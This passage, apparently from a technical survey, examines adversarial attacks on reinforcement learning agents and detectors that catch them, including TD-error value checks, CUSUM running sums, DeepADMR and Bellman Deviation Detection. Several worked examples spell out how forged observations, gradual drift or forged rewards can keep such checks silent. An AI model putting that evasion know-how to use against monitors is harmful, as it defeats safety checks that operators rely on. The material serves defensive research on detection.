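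Lin and colleagues expected that altering fewer frames would help an attack avoid detection, but they did not test a detector. The benefit depends on how often the detector catches a single altered frame. If errors were independent, a detector that caught 5% of altered frames would miss an attack on 100 frames about 0.6% of the time and an attack on 25 frames about 28% of the time. A detector that caught 70% of altered frames would almost never miss all 25. Altering fewer frames does not make any one of them look more normal, so it helps the attacker mainly against weak detectors, or in tasks where one or two wrong actions are enough for the attack to succeed. It can also weaken a detector that averages its scores over a window of frames.

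The same paper describes an "enchanting" attack, which leads the agent step by step to a state the attacker has chosen. It succeeded more than 70% of the time in three of the five games when the target was fewer than 40 steps away. The damage comes from the state that the series of actions leads to, and any one of those actions might be reasonable in another situation. A later paper, *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), describes an attack on teams of agents that is also timed by its effect over several steps. It tends to start where it would most reduce the team's expected reward over those steps.

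### Perturbations correlated across steps

A perturbation can also keep its usual size at every step while its values become correlated over time. Nasvytis and colleagues isolated this effect in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning*. Their agents always received noisy observations, and at a random moment the noise changed from independent to correlated across steps, at the same strength. The new noise depended on its value either one or two steps earlier.

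In the simplest test in the paper that introduced the detector DEXTER, the observations were only noise. A detector that predicts the next state from the present one had AUROCs of 0.51 and 0.50 for the two kinds of correlation. DEXTER, which computes many statistics over the last ten steps, reached 0.89 and 0.83. With a rule that adds up the scores over time, DEXTER needed an average of 20 and 28 steps to raise an alarm, while the next-state predictor needed 200.

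Looking at more than one observation is not always enough. The next-state predictor uses two successive steps, and on a simulated robot arm it had AUROCs of 0.81–0.87 when the noise depended on the previous step, but 0.50–0.51 when it depended on the step before that. With the longer dependence, the odd-numbered and even-numbered steps form two separate series, so the noise in neighbouring readings is as unrelated as it was before the change. A detector that compares only neighbouring readings therefore can't detect the change, just as a per-input detector fails on the coin flips. DEXTER's ten-step window covers both series, but it scored only 0.60–0.63 on this test, so a detector can have the evidence in its window and still use it poorly.

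The noise in those tests was random. In *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning*, He, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to produce harmful perturbations that depend on the ones before them. They tested this attack, AAT, on six Atari games, on simulated bodies that walk, hop or balance, and on a football simulator. The attacker either had full access to the agent or had to practise on substitute agents. The table gives average game scores for agents trained with deep Q-learning and includes FGSM, a simple gradient attack, for comparison.

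| Game | No attack | FGSM, full access | AAT, full access | FGSM, substitute | AAT, substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 355.8 | 34.3 | 6.6 | 118.3 | 28.3 |
| Pong | 19.8 | −20.3 | −21.0 | 18.4 | −18.3 |
| Chopper Command | 3,555.8 | 401.3 | 408.7 | 2,015.5 | 568.6 |

With full access, FGSM does nearly as much damage in two of these games, but the difference is large when the attacker has only a substitute. For the other three Atari games, most of the published averages for the substitute setting are identical to the full-access ones, which suggests a copying error, so it is safer to leave them out of the comparison. In the football simulator, the gradient attacks often made a player lose the ball, while AAT tended to make the player pass it to an opponent. Passing is an ordinary action, and it is harmful here because of who receives the ball.

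He and colleagues then gave 1,000 altered game states from each attack to two per-input detectors. EPS-AD measures how far an input lies from natural ones, and Layer Regression (LR) looks for uneven effects across a network's layers. The table shows the share of altered states that EPS-AD flagged. AdvRL-GAN and PIA are two earlier attacks that also learn from rewards but, according to He and colleagues, do not account for past perturbations.

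| Attack | Pong | Seaquest | Qbert |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 83% | 87% | 79% |
| Strategically timed attack | 69% | 74% | 73% |
| AdvRL-GAN | 43% | 65% | 56% |
| PIA | 44% | 49% | 44% |
| AAT | 45% | 43% | 47% |

LR flagged fewer of AAT's states: 35% in Pong, 39% in Seaquest and 42% in Qbert. He et al. conclude that AAT can effectively evade detection. But they report no false-alarm rate, and without one, readers can't tell whether these detectors did better than chance. If LR flagged 5% of clean frames, it would flag about seven of every 20 attacked frames on average, and about one of every 20 clean frames. Counting the flagged frames would then expose the attack within a second or two of play.

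The results also don't show that correlation over time made AAT hard to detect. PIA was about as hard as AAT for EPS-AD to detect in all three games. He and colleagues also report that AAT changes the images less than the other attacks do, which alone could explain the low detection rates. Their experiment shows that a temporally planned attack can be damaging and difficult for two per-input detectors to detect. It doesn't show that a check across steps would have caught the attack, because they tested no sequence-based detector.

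Blurring each frame with a filter raised the deep Q-learning agent's Pong score under AAT from −21.0 to 3.0, still below the 18.2 it scored with the filter and no attack. The perturbations must therefore still depend partly on fine detail in single frames, which is what feature squeezing checks for.

### When every step leaves a trace

A per-input detector can catch an attack that lasts many steps. In He and colleagues' experiments, FGSM altered states throughout the run, and the two detectors flagged 77–87% of the altered states. The strategically timed attack altered fewer frames, but EPS-AD still flagged about 70% of those. The first part of the divergence in the chain rule is large for these attacks, so a per-input detector may need only one or two frames to detect them, and a long attack gives it more chances.

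Detectors of satellite spoofing show a similar contrast, although they already use predictions from earlier steps. Those that were near chance against Panda's optimised shifts had AUROCs close to 1.0 against conventional spoofing that pushed the drone away from its goal or followed a regular wave.

A detector that looks at only a few steps can even outperform one that needs a longer window of data. Nasvytis and colleagues also tested severe changes to how a balancing pole on a cart responds, such as a constant push or a strong error in every action. Their next-state predictor reached AUROCs of 0.90–1.0 and raised an alarm after one to three steps on average. DEXTER, which needs a window of data, reached only 0.55–0.71 and took at least 50 steps. The researchers suggest running both kinds of detector together.

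Drifting slowly does not help an attacker if the trace that the detector looks for does not depend on the size of the drift. *Detecting Formation-Preserving GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms through Transmitter Parallax* (2026) uses the fact that drones in different places see a nearby transmitter differently from a distant satellite. That difference depends on the transmitter's distance, so a false offset that grows slowly leaves the same trace as one that appears at once. The paper's simulations cover only one rate of growth. Its test compares several receivers over a window of time, but the trace is present from the start of the attack.

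### A parallel from image classifiers

Some attacks take many steps even against image classifiers, which don't make sequential decisions. In a query attack, the attacker sends a classifier many versions of an image and uses each answer to choose the next version. A single query may look harmless, so stateful detectors record past queries and look for suspicious series. Blacklight, for example, raises an alarm when queries are too similar. Innocent queries, such as successive images from a security camera, can also be this similar.

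*Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) added a second check. Once the detector finds a series of at least 15 similar queries, it applies a standard statistical test to the probabilities the classifier returned. These probabilities tend to change steadily during an attack, because each query builds on earlier answers. Lee and colleagues expected no such trend for camera images.

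In the test, 50 queries from each attack were hidden among thousands of ordinary images and camera stills. On average across five attacks on ImageNet, Blacklight with its recommended settings caught 91% of attack queries and flagged 42% of benign ones. Stricter settings removed the false alarms but cut detection to 54%. The two-stage detector caught essentially all the attack queries and flagged 6% of benign ones, and it needed no more than 45 queries on average to identify an attack.

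Camera images make this approach hard to apply to agents. A person walking steadily towards a camera could also make a classifier's probabilities rise in a regular way. An agent's successive observations are nearly always similar and correlated. For example, a drone's next position is close to its last one. A detector for agents therefore cannot rely on correlation alone and needs some prediction of how one step should lead to the next.

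## How does a check on an agent's value estimates work?

Many trained agents already have a critic that makes this kind of prediction, a running estimate of the reward still to come. Unlike a detector that predicts the whole next observation, a value-consistency check compares one number per step, which should change only when something relevant to the reward changes. For example, a drone's value estimate should change if a forged position puts the drone next to an obstacle, but not if an odd cloud appears in its camera image.

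### The temporal-difference error

Sutton and Barto illustrate the temporal-difference (TD) error with a drive home from work in *Temporal-Difference Learning*, a chapter of their textbook on reinforcement learning. A driver leaves the office expecting to be home in 30 minutes. Reaching the car takes 5 minutes, and because it is raining, the driver now expects the rest of the trip to take 35, which raises the predicted total to 40. The prediction falls by 5 minutes after a clear stretch of motorway, then rises by 5 and by another 3 because of a slow lorry. The driver gets home after 43 minutes, as last predicted. The revisions of +10, −5, +5, +3 and 0 are the TD errors.

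For an agent that moves from state s to state s′ and receives reward r, the error is

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

In the driving example, minutes replace rewards and γ is 1, so a positive error means the trip is taking longer than predicted. For an agent, a positive error means the step went better than the critic predicted. Some papers subtract in the opposite order, which reverses the sign.

On clean data, the errors of an accurate critic average zero. The Bellman equation sets V(s) equal to the expected value of r + γV(s′), so subtracting V(s) leaves nothing:

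expected value of δ in state s = expected value of [ r + γV(s′) ] − V(s) = 0

This holds separately for every state, as long as the agent follows the policy whose value the critic learned. Individual errors still vary, because a gust may push a drone back at one step and forward at the next. Even with a perfect critic, a detector therefore has to distinguish an attack from this ordinary variation.

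The error for a step depends on the reward and the next observation, so the check can compute it only one step later. The check can therefore react to a bad action only after the action has had its effect. A forged observation, however, enters the previous step's error as s′ as soon as it arrives. If the reward for that previous step has also arrived, the check can raise an alarm before the agent acts on the forged observation.

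### Why bad actions produce negative errors

The advantage of an action, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), is how much better or worse it is than what the policy does on average in that state. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, show that the expected TD error after an action equals this advantage if the critic is accurate:

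expected value of δ after action a in state s = Q(s, a) − V(s) = A(s, a)

Some reinforcement learning algorithms use temporal-difference (TD) errors in training to decide which actions the agent should take more often. A detector can use the same errors to identify when the agent's actions have become worse.

In the earlier drone example, with a reward of −1 per step and γ = 0.9, the drone's value two steps from the goal was 8. Flying on brings it to a state with a value of 10, so the error is −1 + 0.9 × 10 − 8 = 0. If it hovers instead, it stays two steps away, and the error is −1 + 0.9 × 8 − 8 = −1.8. This error equals the advantage of hovering, which is its Q-value of 6.2 minus the state's value of 8.

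Many agents have a critic that estimates Q instead of V, and this changes what the check can detect. The usual error is then

δ = r + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

where a is the action the agent took and a′ is the one its policy chooses next. With an accurate critic, this error averages zero after any action, however bad, because Q(s, a) already includes the cost of taking it. For the hovering drone it is −1 + 0.9 × 8 − 6.2 = 0. To recover the −1.8, the check would have to subtract the value of the action the policy normally takes in that state, which requires knowing the true state.

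Panda and Rani and Franceschetti both use a Q-based error, so a bad choice of action can't explain a sustained shift in its average. The shift must have another cause, such as readings that don't fit the rewards, altered dynamics or the critic's own mistakes.

### From single errors to lost reward

The changes in the driver's estimate add up to 13 minutes, exactly the difference between the 43 minutes the trip took and the 30 the driver first predicted. The same is true of an agent's TD errors if each is discounted like a reward. For two steps,

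δ₀ + γδ₁ = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²V(s₂) − V(s₀)

because the first error contains +γV(s₁) and the second, after discounting, contains −γV(s₁). Over K steps, every estimate except the first and last cancels:

δ₀ + γδ₁ + … + γᴷ⁻¹δₖ₋₁ = r₀ + γr₁ + … + γᴷ⁻¹rₖ₋₁ + γᴷV(sₖ) − V(s₀)

If the run ends at step K, no reward remains, so V(s_K) is zero. The discounted sum of errors is then the return the agent collected minus the return the critic predicted at the start.

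If the check stops before the run ends, the term γᴷV(sₖ) estimates the rewards still to come, as *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) explains. With γ = 0.9, the last value estimate has a weight of 0.35 after ten steps and less than 0.01 after 50. With γ = 0.99, the weights are 0.90 and 0.61. For an agent that plans far ahead, the sum over a short window therefore depends heavily on the critic's estimate for the last observation, which the attacker may have forged.

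Sutton and Barto add that the identity is exact only if V does not change during the run, so it would not hold exactly for an agent that keeps learning after deployment. Such an agent's critic might also adapt to a long attack until the errors looked normal again.

The telescoping sum leads to the performance-difference lemma, which links the errors to the harm an attack does. Let π be the agent's normal policy and V its value. An attacker who alters observations makes the agent behave, in terms of the true states, as though it followed some other policy π′. Averaging the discounted sum over complete attacked runs gives

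expected discounted sum of δ = (return under π′) − (return under π)

The right-hand side is the change in expected return that the attack causes. The lemma is usually written with advantages:

(return under π′) − (return under π) = 1/(1 − γ) × average of A(s, a)

The average covers the states and actions in attacked runs and gives later steps less weight. *Semiparametric Off-Policy Inference for Optimal Policy Values under Possible Non-Uniqueness* (2025) proves the lemma by telescoping and credits it to Kakade and Langford. In *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (2002), they wanted to know how far a learner could change its policy and still be sure of improving, and were not concerned with attacks.

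The lemma means that an attack cannot lower the expected return without making the expected errors negative overall, but the errors at individual steps may still be tiny. With γ = 0.99, an attack that lowers the return by 20 points has an average advantage of only −0.2 per step. If clean errors have a standard deviation of 2, that shift is too small to detect at any one step, which is why many value checks add up errors over time.

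The lemma requires the check to use true states and true rewards, and the critic to be accurate. An attack that overwrites a drone's motor commands may leave the states and rewards intact. Forged observations violate the true-state requirement, because the check then evaluates V at the forged readings and the individual errors no longer equal advantages.

Part of the result still holds in that case. The value estimates in the middle of a run cancel whatever they are, so if the first observation is genuine and the rewards are true, the discounted sum over a complete run still equals the actual return minus the initial prediction. But this sum can't be computed until the run is over, after the harm is done.

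### A worked example

If an agent receives a reward of 1 at every step and γ is 0.9, the value of each state is 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. The error on a normal step is then 1 + 0.9 × 10 − 10 = 0. The table shows how different kinds of interference change this error.

| Event | Reward | Estimate before | Estimate after | TD error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal step | 1 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| A forged observation arrives | 1 | 10 | 6 | −3.6 |
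| The next observation is genuine | 1 | 6 | 10 | +4 |
| Both observations are forgeries | 1 | 6 | 6 | +0.4 |
| A harmful action leads to a worse state | 1 | 10 | 7 | −2.7 |

The single forgery causes two large errors of opposite sign. If it doesn't change the agent's action, it does no harm, and the discounted sum of the errors is −3.6 + 0.9 × 4 = 0. A detector that tests individual errors would flag the forgery, but one that tests only their discounted sum would not.

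If the attacker forges every observation so that the critic's estimate is always 6, each error is only +0.4. An attack that starts partway through a run also causes the −3.6 error when it begins, but no other error that large occurs while the forgery continues.

The harmful action in the last row actually moves the agent to a state with a value of 7. If that state gives a reward of 0.7 per step from then on, the later errors are 0.7 + 0.9 × 7 − 7 = 0, so the whole loss appears at once, as an error of −2.7.

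An attacker could hide that jump by forging the later observations so that the critic's estimate stays at 10. The error for the harmful step is then 0, but the agent now collects only 0.7 per step, so every later error is 0.7 + 9 − 10 = −0.3. Over an unlimited run, the discounted sum of these small errors is still −2.7, the same as the single large error they replace. If the attacker also reports a reward of 1 at each step, every error is 0 and the check detects nothing.

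### Where the errors stay small

The effect of a forged observation on the check depends only on how far it shifts the critic's estimate. Call the shift c at one step and c′ at the next. If the rewards are unchanged, the error changes by

γc′ − c

A nearly constant shift mostly cancels. If c and c′ are equal, the remainder is −(1 − γ)c, which is +0.4 for a shift of −4 when γ is 0.9, but only +0.04 when γ is 0.99. An attacker can also avoid the large error at the start by lowering the estimate gradually. With γ at 0.9, lowering it by 0.1 per step over 40 steps keeps the errors between −0.09 and +0.4. The check can therefore have the same difficulty with slow drift as other detectors if the drift changes the value smoothly. A small drift that suddenly appears to put the drone inside an obstacle's danger zone would be easier to catch.

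The same cancellation affects the critic's own mistakes. When two successive estimates are wrong in the same direction, their errors partly cancel. *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?* (2022) compares value functions trained to minimise the mismatch between successive estimates directly with ones trained by an iterative method. The first group had less mismatch but were further from the true values. In the paper's tests on data collected by other policies, some value functions had almost no mismatch but large errors in the values themselves. Small TD errors on clean data therefore don't show that a critic is accurate, and the lemma requires an accurate one.

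**A forgery that leaves the value unchanged** has a shift of zero. In the earlier example of a signal that alternates between 0 and 1, suppose the agent earns 1 for pressing the right button and nothing for pressing the wrong one. V is then 10 for both readings, so the critic's estimate stays at 10 when the attacker replaces the signal with coin flips. If the check uses true rewards, every wrong press still gives an error of 0 + 9 − 10 = −1. Half the presses are wrong, so the average error is −0.5 and the expected discounted total is −5, which equals the change in return caused by the attack. Without true rewards, neither the value check nor a per-input detector can detect the attack, but a simple check for repeated readings still can.

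This case also shows that normal TD errors can provide only limited reassurance. *Curriculum-Adapted Robust Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction in Adversarial Environments* (Panda, Perrusquía and Guo, 2025) trains a drone on increasingly strong perturbations while keeping the distribution of its TD errors similar from one stage to the next. It bounds the performance lost to a new attack, provided that the distribution of TD errors stays close to that of the last training stage. The derivation assumes that any change in how observations follow one another changes the TD errors by a corresponding amount. That assumption fails for the coin flips if the attacker also forges the rewards.

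A signed average can hide large errors because positive and negative ones cancel. If an attacker forges every second observation in the worked example, the errors alternate between −3.6 and +4, so their average is +0.2 even though their average size is 3.8. A detector can avoid this by using absolute or squared errors, but random variation makes absolute errors positive in clean runs too, so the detector has to learn what size is normal. Absolute errors also don't add up to the lost return, so a harmless disturbance can score as highly as a damaging one. In the drone simulations, Panda averaged signed errors over whole flights, where attacked and clean runs differed more clearly than they did at single steps.

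**An inaccurate critic** produces errors even without an attack. If no estimate is wrong by more than ε, Rani and Franceschetti's bound allows the average error for a given state and action to reach (1 + γ)ε. With ε = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, that is 0.95, more than twice the +0.4 caused by the constant forgery. The average can also shift because engineers often let an agent explore at random during training and turn exploration off for deployment. If the critic learned the value of the exploring policy, the deployed agent will usually do slightly better than predicted, and its clean errors will average above zero.

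A detector can partly correct for this by comparing new errors with those from clean runs instead of with zero. Yahja, Kaviani and colleagues (2023) did this in *DeepADMR* for agents that route messages through a network of moving radios. They recorded the TD errors of normal operation and measured how unusual each new error was. They point out that the clean errors need not be close to zero. This comparison removes a steady bias, but it can't restore information that the critic never learned. If the critic gives the same value to a safe state and a dangerous one, a forged input that swaps them will not affect the errors until the rewards change.

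**Missing or forged rewards** are often the most serious practical problem. During training, a simulator can calculate a reward from facts that no sensor measures. The reward in Panda's drone simulation depends on the true distance to obstacles, which the drone may not know in flight. Calculating the reward from the drone's own position estimate would not help, because a forged position would produce a matching forged reward. The check would then test only whether the forged flight was plausible in itself, and a replay of old observations and their rewards would largely pass.

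Yahja and colleagues instead designed the reward so that each radio could calculate it during operation. A radio gains reward when exactly one neighbour acknowledges a packet and loses reward when none or several do. In one test scenario, a jammer near the sender prevents it from receiving acknowledgements, so the reward falls and the TD errors change. An attacker who could forge acknowledgements might still hide the disruption from the check. If rewards arrive late, for example only when a task ends, the check has to rely almost entirely on the critic's estimates until then.

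### An early version from Intel

Intel patented a simpler check in Wang, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Techniques to Detect Perturbation Attacks with an Actor-Critic Framework*, which continues an application first filed in August 2018. In an actor-critic agent, which has a policy network and a separate critic, engineers usually stop using the critic once training is over. Wang and colleagues keep it running, so that it gives a score sₜ to each pair of observation and action, and raise an alarm when

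| sₜ − sₜ₋₁ | > threshold

The patent calls this a temporal difference, but the formula contains neither the reward nor the discount factor. Wang and colleagues expect the critic's scores to stay high and stable in normal operation but to fluctuate and then fall under attack as poor actions lead towards a crash.

Leaving out the reward makes the check usable when no reward is available, and an attacker gains nothing by forging rewards. But the detector can't distinguish an attack from an expected change in value. As the drone in the earlier example approaches its goal, the critic's score rises from 6.2 to 8 and then to 10. The TD error is zero at both steps, but the patent's measure is 1.8 and then 2. If the drone wrongly hovers when it is two steps away, the critic scores that action at 6.2, the same as the action before it. The patent's measure is then zero, so the mistake looks more normal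 than a correct approach. The check should work better for a car on an open road, where the value changes little from one moment to the next.

Wang and colleagues list three advantages of a critic over hand-written rules and detectors trained on labelled attacks: it needs no human labels for training, it can take in data from many sensors at once, and it evaluates the agent's action as well as its observation. They argue that a perturbation too subtle to notice in the sensor data may still be detectable from the agent's poor behaviour. That argument is strongest when the critic has a source of information the attacker can't alter. In the patent, the critic reads the same perturbed sensor data as the agent. If an attacker makes a clear road look like one with an obstacle ahead, the agent will brake and the critic will rate braking as a good action.

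The patent's suggested way of setting the threshold requires examples of attacks, although the critic itself does not. Engineers run the system with and without an attack and compare the scores. If the highest clean score is no greater than the average attacked score, it becomes the threshold. Otherwise, they set the threshold one to two standard deviations above the clean average. If clean scores followed a bell curve, this would flag about 16% of clean steps at one standard deviation and about 2% at two. At the five steps per second used in the patent's driving example, even the higher threshold would cause a false alarm about every nine seconds.

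The patent illustrates the method in TORCS, a car-racing simulator. In the example run, an FGSM attack of size 0.005 starts at step 200, and the detector's score crosses the threshold some steps later. The patent also reports an AUROC of 0.92, compared with 0.39 for what it calls the random case.

That comparison is hard to interpret because the patent does not explain what was random. A detector that guessed should score about 0.5, so 0.39 would be odd unless the test was small. The 0.39 could instead refer to an attack in the patent that adds random noise. In that case, the detector usually gave attacked cases lower scores than clean ones, so it worked against FGSM but not against simple noise.

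The text doesn't give the number of runs, the false-alarm rate at the chosen threshold or the average detection delay, and it doesn't state whether the AUROC was calculated over steps or whole drives. It includes no comparison with a per-input detector, so the 0.92 can't show that using the critic over time was better than examining each observation alone. Neither of the two attacks it describes was designed to evade the detector.

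## How are errors added up over many steps, and when is detection guaranteed?

A detector with a 1% false-alarm rate per step raises at least one false alarm in 63% of clean 100-step runs if false alarms are independent across steps. A higher threshold would prevent most of those alarms, but the detector would also miss weak attacks. If an attack shifts the average TD error by 0.2 times its standard deviation on clean steps, a single TD error distinguishes attacked steps from clean ones with an AUROC of 0.56, hardly better than chance. The mean of 100 independent TD errors has a tenth of the standard deviation, so the same shift amounts to 2 standard deviations and the AUROC rises to 0.92.

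TD errors suit this kind of averaging better than most signals. If the critic is accurate, the expected error on clean data is zero in every state, whatever happened before. Errors at different steps are therefore uncorrelated, even when successive observations look almost the same. If the critic is inaccurate, the errors can be correlated, which makes averaging less effective. For example, if each error had a correlation of 0.5 with the one before it, and the correlation halved with every further step, averaging 100 errors would reduce noise only as much as averaging about 33 independent ones, and the AUROC would be 0.79.

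### Running sums

A fixed averaging window works poorly when an attack's start and strength are unknown. A short window misses weak attacks, while a long one mixes the start of a strong attack with many clean steps. The cumulative sum (CUSUM), which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954 for quality control, needs no window. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (Halme and Koivunen, 2026) contrasts it with an earlier rule by Shewhart, which raises an alarm as soon as one measurement falls outside fixed limits and ignores all earlier measurements.

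CUSUM starts at W₀ = 0 and updates the sum after each reading xₙ:

Wₙ = max(0, Wₙ₋₁ + log [ f₁(xₙ) / f₀(xₙ) ])

Here f₀(xₙ) is the probability density of the reading in normal operation, f₁(xₙ) is its density under attack, and the logarithm is natural. The detector raises an alarm when the sum exceeds a threshold b. Suppose the readings have a standard deviation of 1 and an attack moves their mean from 0 to 0.5. The logarithm is then 0.5xₙ − 0.125, which averages −0.125 on clean steps and +0.125 on attacked ones. The sum stays close to zero until the attack begins, then climbs. Without the floor at zero, a long clean run would push the sum far below zero, and the attack would have to reverse that entire drop before it could cause an alarm.

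Raising b makes false alarms rarer and detection slower. Halme and Koivunen show that, for independent readings, the average number of clean steps before a false alarm is at least eᵇ, so b = 6.9 guarantees an average of at least about 1,000. The table compares CUSUM with Shewhart's rule when both raise a false alarm after 1,000 clean steps on average. The figures are approximate and assume independent, normally distributed readings and a CUSUM tuned to the true size of the shift.

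| Shift in the mean (standard deviations) | Average steps to detect it, Shewhart's rule | Average steps to detect it, CUSUM |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 520 | 110 |
| 0.5 | 210 | 31 |
| 1 | 55 | 10 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 |

Adding up errors is very useful against weak attacks and makes almost no difference against strong ones.

At ten decisions a second, one false alarm per 1,000 steps means one in less than two minutes, so most operators would want far fewer. Making them rarer lengthens the detection delay only modestly, because the delay grows with the logarithm of the time between false alarms. In Halme and Koivunen's simulation of a 0.5 shift, the delay rose linearly with that logarithm, with a slope of one over the KL divergence between attacked and clean readings. The divergence here is 0.5²/2 = 0.125, so making false alarms ten times rarer adds about 18 steps to the delay. Reducing them to one a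 day would lengthen the delay from about 3 seconds to 8 or 9. For a shift of 0.2, the delay would go from 11 seconds to about 45.

CUSUM has the shortest worst-case delay of any detector with the same average time to a false alarm, provided that the readings are independent and the defender knows both distributions, but neither condition is safe to assume. A CUSUM tuned to a shift of 0.5 drifts upwards only if the real shift exceeds 0.25. If the shift is smaller, the sum keeps falling back to zero and crosses the threshold only by chance.

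Dependence between readings breaks the eᵇ guarantee, but a defender with enough clean recordings can set the threshold by simulation instead. *Detecting Rewards Deterioration in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (2020) does this for an agent that works in episodes. The procedure draws whole clean episodes at random, joins them into a long artificial run, and applies the test whenever the real monitor would, over every stretch of past data the monitor would examine. It records the most suspicious result in the run and repeats the process many times. A threshold that only 1% of these artificial runs cross gives a 1% false-alarm rate for the entire run, however many tests the run contains. Keeping episodes whole preserves any dependence between steps within an episode, but the method assumes that one episode doesn't affect the next.

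Designers of reinforcement learning detectors have only recently adopted running sums. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* criticises earlier detectors for deciding from each step's score alone, and it adds up DEXTER's scores with a form of CUSUM. *DEEDEE* (Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues, 2025) also offers a CUSUM version of a much lighter detector, which replaces DEXTER's 794 statistics per observed quantity with two: the mean of a window and the similarity of the latest reading to the others in it. Aljaafari and colleagues report about 600 times less computation and accuracy about 5 percentage points higher than strong alternatives. Both detectors work on observations and need no critic.

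### DeepADMR

The CUSUM formula requires f₁, the distribution of errors under attack, which a defender seldom knows. Kurt, Yılmaz and Wang (2018), in *Real-Time Nonparametric Anomaly Detection in High-Dimensional Settings*, replaced the likelihood ratio with a score that needs only normal data. Yahja and colleagues built DeepADMR by applying this method to the TD errors of their routing agents, in four steps:

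1. They run the trained agents in normal conditions and record the TD errors.
2. They measure how isolated each error is by its distance from its nearest neighbours among the recorded errors.
3. In operation, each radio computes the same distance for every new TD error. The tail probability p is the share of the clean distances that are larger.
4. The radio adds log(α/p) to a running sum that cannot fall below zero, and raises an alarm when the sum reaches a threshold h.

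The number α sets which errors count as outliers. With α = 0.05, an error with p = 0.01 adds 1.6 to the sum, while a typical error with p = 0.5 subtracts 2.3. A single outlier from a moment of interference soon disappears from the sum, but several in quick succession raise it. An error more isolated than all the recorded ones would have p = 0, which would make the sum infinite. Kurt and colleagues suggest replacing zero with 1/N, where N is the number of recorded distances. If N is 1,000, a single error can then add at most 3.9.

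Kurt and colleagues prove that the sum does not keep growing on clean data if α is below 1/e, or about 0.37. On clean data, p is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so −log p averages 1 and the average contribution per step is 1 + log α. If α were above 1/e, this average would be positive and the sum would grow without any attack. For α = 0.05, their formula gives an average of at least about e^(0.94h) steps before a false alarm, so h has to be 7.3 to guarantee an average of 1,000 clean steps. Their simulations suggest that 4.1 would be enough.

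Both figures assume that the errors are independent and that there is a large set of clean errors. Kurt and colleagues give no comparable result for the detection delay, because the delay depends on how the attack changes the errors.

They argue that accumulating evidence this way can reveal small, persistent changes that outlier detectors miss, and Yahja and colleagues also describe the method as sensitive to small shifts. This is true only within limits, because an error raises the sum only if it is an outlier at level α. Suppose clean TD errors follow a bell curve and an attack puts every error exactly one standard deviation above the clean mean. About 32% of clean errors are at least that far from the mean, so p is 0.32. With α = 0.05, each attacked step contributes log(0.05/0.32) = −1.9, and the sum stays at zero. The mean of 100 such errors, however, would lie ten of its own standard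 deviations from the clean mean. A larger α would help, but even the maximum of 0.37 gives only about +0.14 per step.

Yahja and colleagues trained the routing policy on networks of 12 radios, with random speeds, areas and amounts of traffic but no jamming. They chose settings under which the critic learns from the one-step TD error, which the detector also monitors. In the jamming test, where the sender received no acknowledgements, the TD errors changed persistently and the running sum rose. Yahja and colleagues plot the detection rate against the false-alarm rate, but they report no average detection delay and don't compare DeepADMR with any other detector. A simple count of missing acknowledgements might have worked just as well in this test.

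In the other test, which had no attacker, Yahja and colleagues ran the 12-radio policy on a network of 50, and the sum rose again. They note that the routing policy works properly on larger networks, but the critic had learned its predictions from a smaller one. They set out to detect unfamiliar conditions, so for their purpose this is a success. Someone using the detector to find attacks would have to count the same alarm as false, or find other evidence of its cause. Recording new clean errors at 50 radios would probably remove the alarm, but only if nobody was attacking the network during the recording.

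### Bellman Deviation Detection

The formulas for DeepADMR limit false alarms but don't guarantee that an attack will be detected. Rani and Franceschetti prove guarantees about both false alarms and detection for Bellman Deviation Detection, which they designed to detect learning-based man-in-the-middle attacks. In these attacks, the attacker eavesdrops to estimate how likely each next state is after each state and action, then uses those estimates to make up every state that the agent sees. The rewards match the made-up states, so they don't reveal what the machine is really doing. The only remaining evidence of the attack comes from errors in the attacker's model, so an attacker with a perfect model would leave none.

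For each step, the detector computes the deviation

d = Q̂(s, a) − r − γV̂(s′)

where Q̂ is the agent's learned Q function and V̂(s′) is the highest Q̂ available in the next state. This is the TD error with its sign reversed, so a positive deviation means that the step went worse than predicted. Yahja and colleagues also reverse the sign when they compute errors for DeepADMR, although they first define the TD error in the usual way. The reversal doesn't affect either alarm, because DeepADMR uses distances and Bellman Deviation Detection uses absolute values.

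The detector keeps a separate average of d for every state-action pair, so that deviations of opposite sign at different pairs can't cancel. Averaging within a pair removes the random variation in rewards and next states, leaving the systematic mismatch. The detector then discards pairs with too few visits and raises an alarm if the largest remaining average, in absolute value, exceeds (1 + γ)ε. As before, no Q̂ value differs from the true optimal value Q* by more than ε.

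The threshold follows from the Bellman equation. With no attack, the average deviation for a pair approaches

[ Q̂(s, a) − Q*(s, a) ] + γ × average of [ V*(s′) − V̂(s′) ]

The first bracket is at most ε in size and the second part is at most γε, so an inaccurate critic can't raise any average above (1 + γ)ε once there have been enough visits.

An attack adds a third part, which Rani and Franceschetti call value drift:

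drift(s, a) = (true average of r + γV*(s′)) − (attacker's average of r + γV*(s′))

The first average uses the real probabilities of the next states, while the second uses the attacker's estimates. The minimum value drift Φ is the smallest absolute drift over all pairs. In the worst case, the critic's errors point the other way and hide up to (1 + γ)ε of the drift, so every average under attack is at least Φ − (1 + γ)ε in size. This exceeds the threshold if

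Φ > 2(1 + γ)ε

Rani and Franceschetti call this the information advantage condition, because it requires the agent's learning errors to be small compared with the attacker's. When it holds, the probability of detecting the attack without false alarms approaches 1 as the number of visits grows.

With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, the threshold is 0.19 and Φ must exceed 0.38. Suppose an action leads to a state worth 10 or a state worth 5 with equal probability, but the attacker believes the probabilities are 60% and 40%. If the reward is the same either way, the size of the drift is 0.9 × 0.1 × 5 = 0.45. Detection would be guaranteed if the drift were at least this large at every other pair. With a critic whose ε is 0.15, the drift would have to exceed 0.57, so the guarantee would no longer apply.

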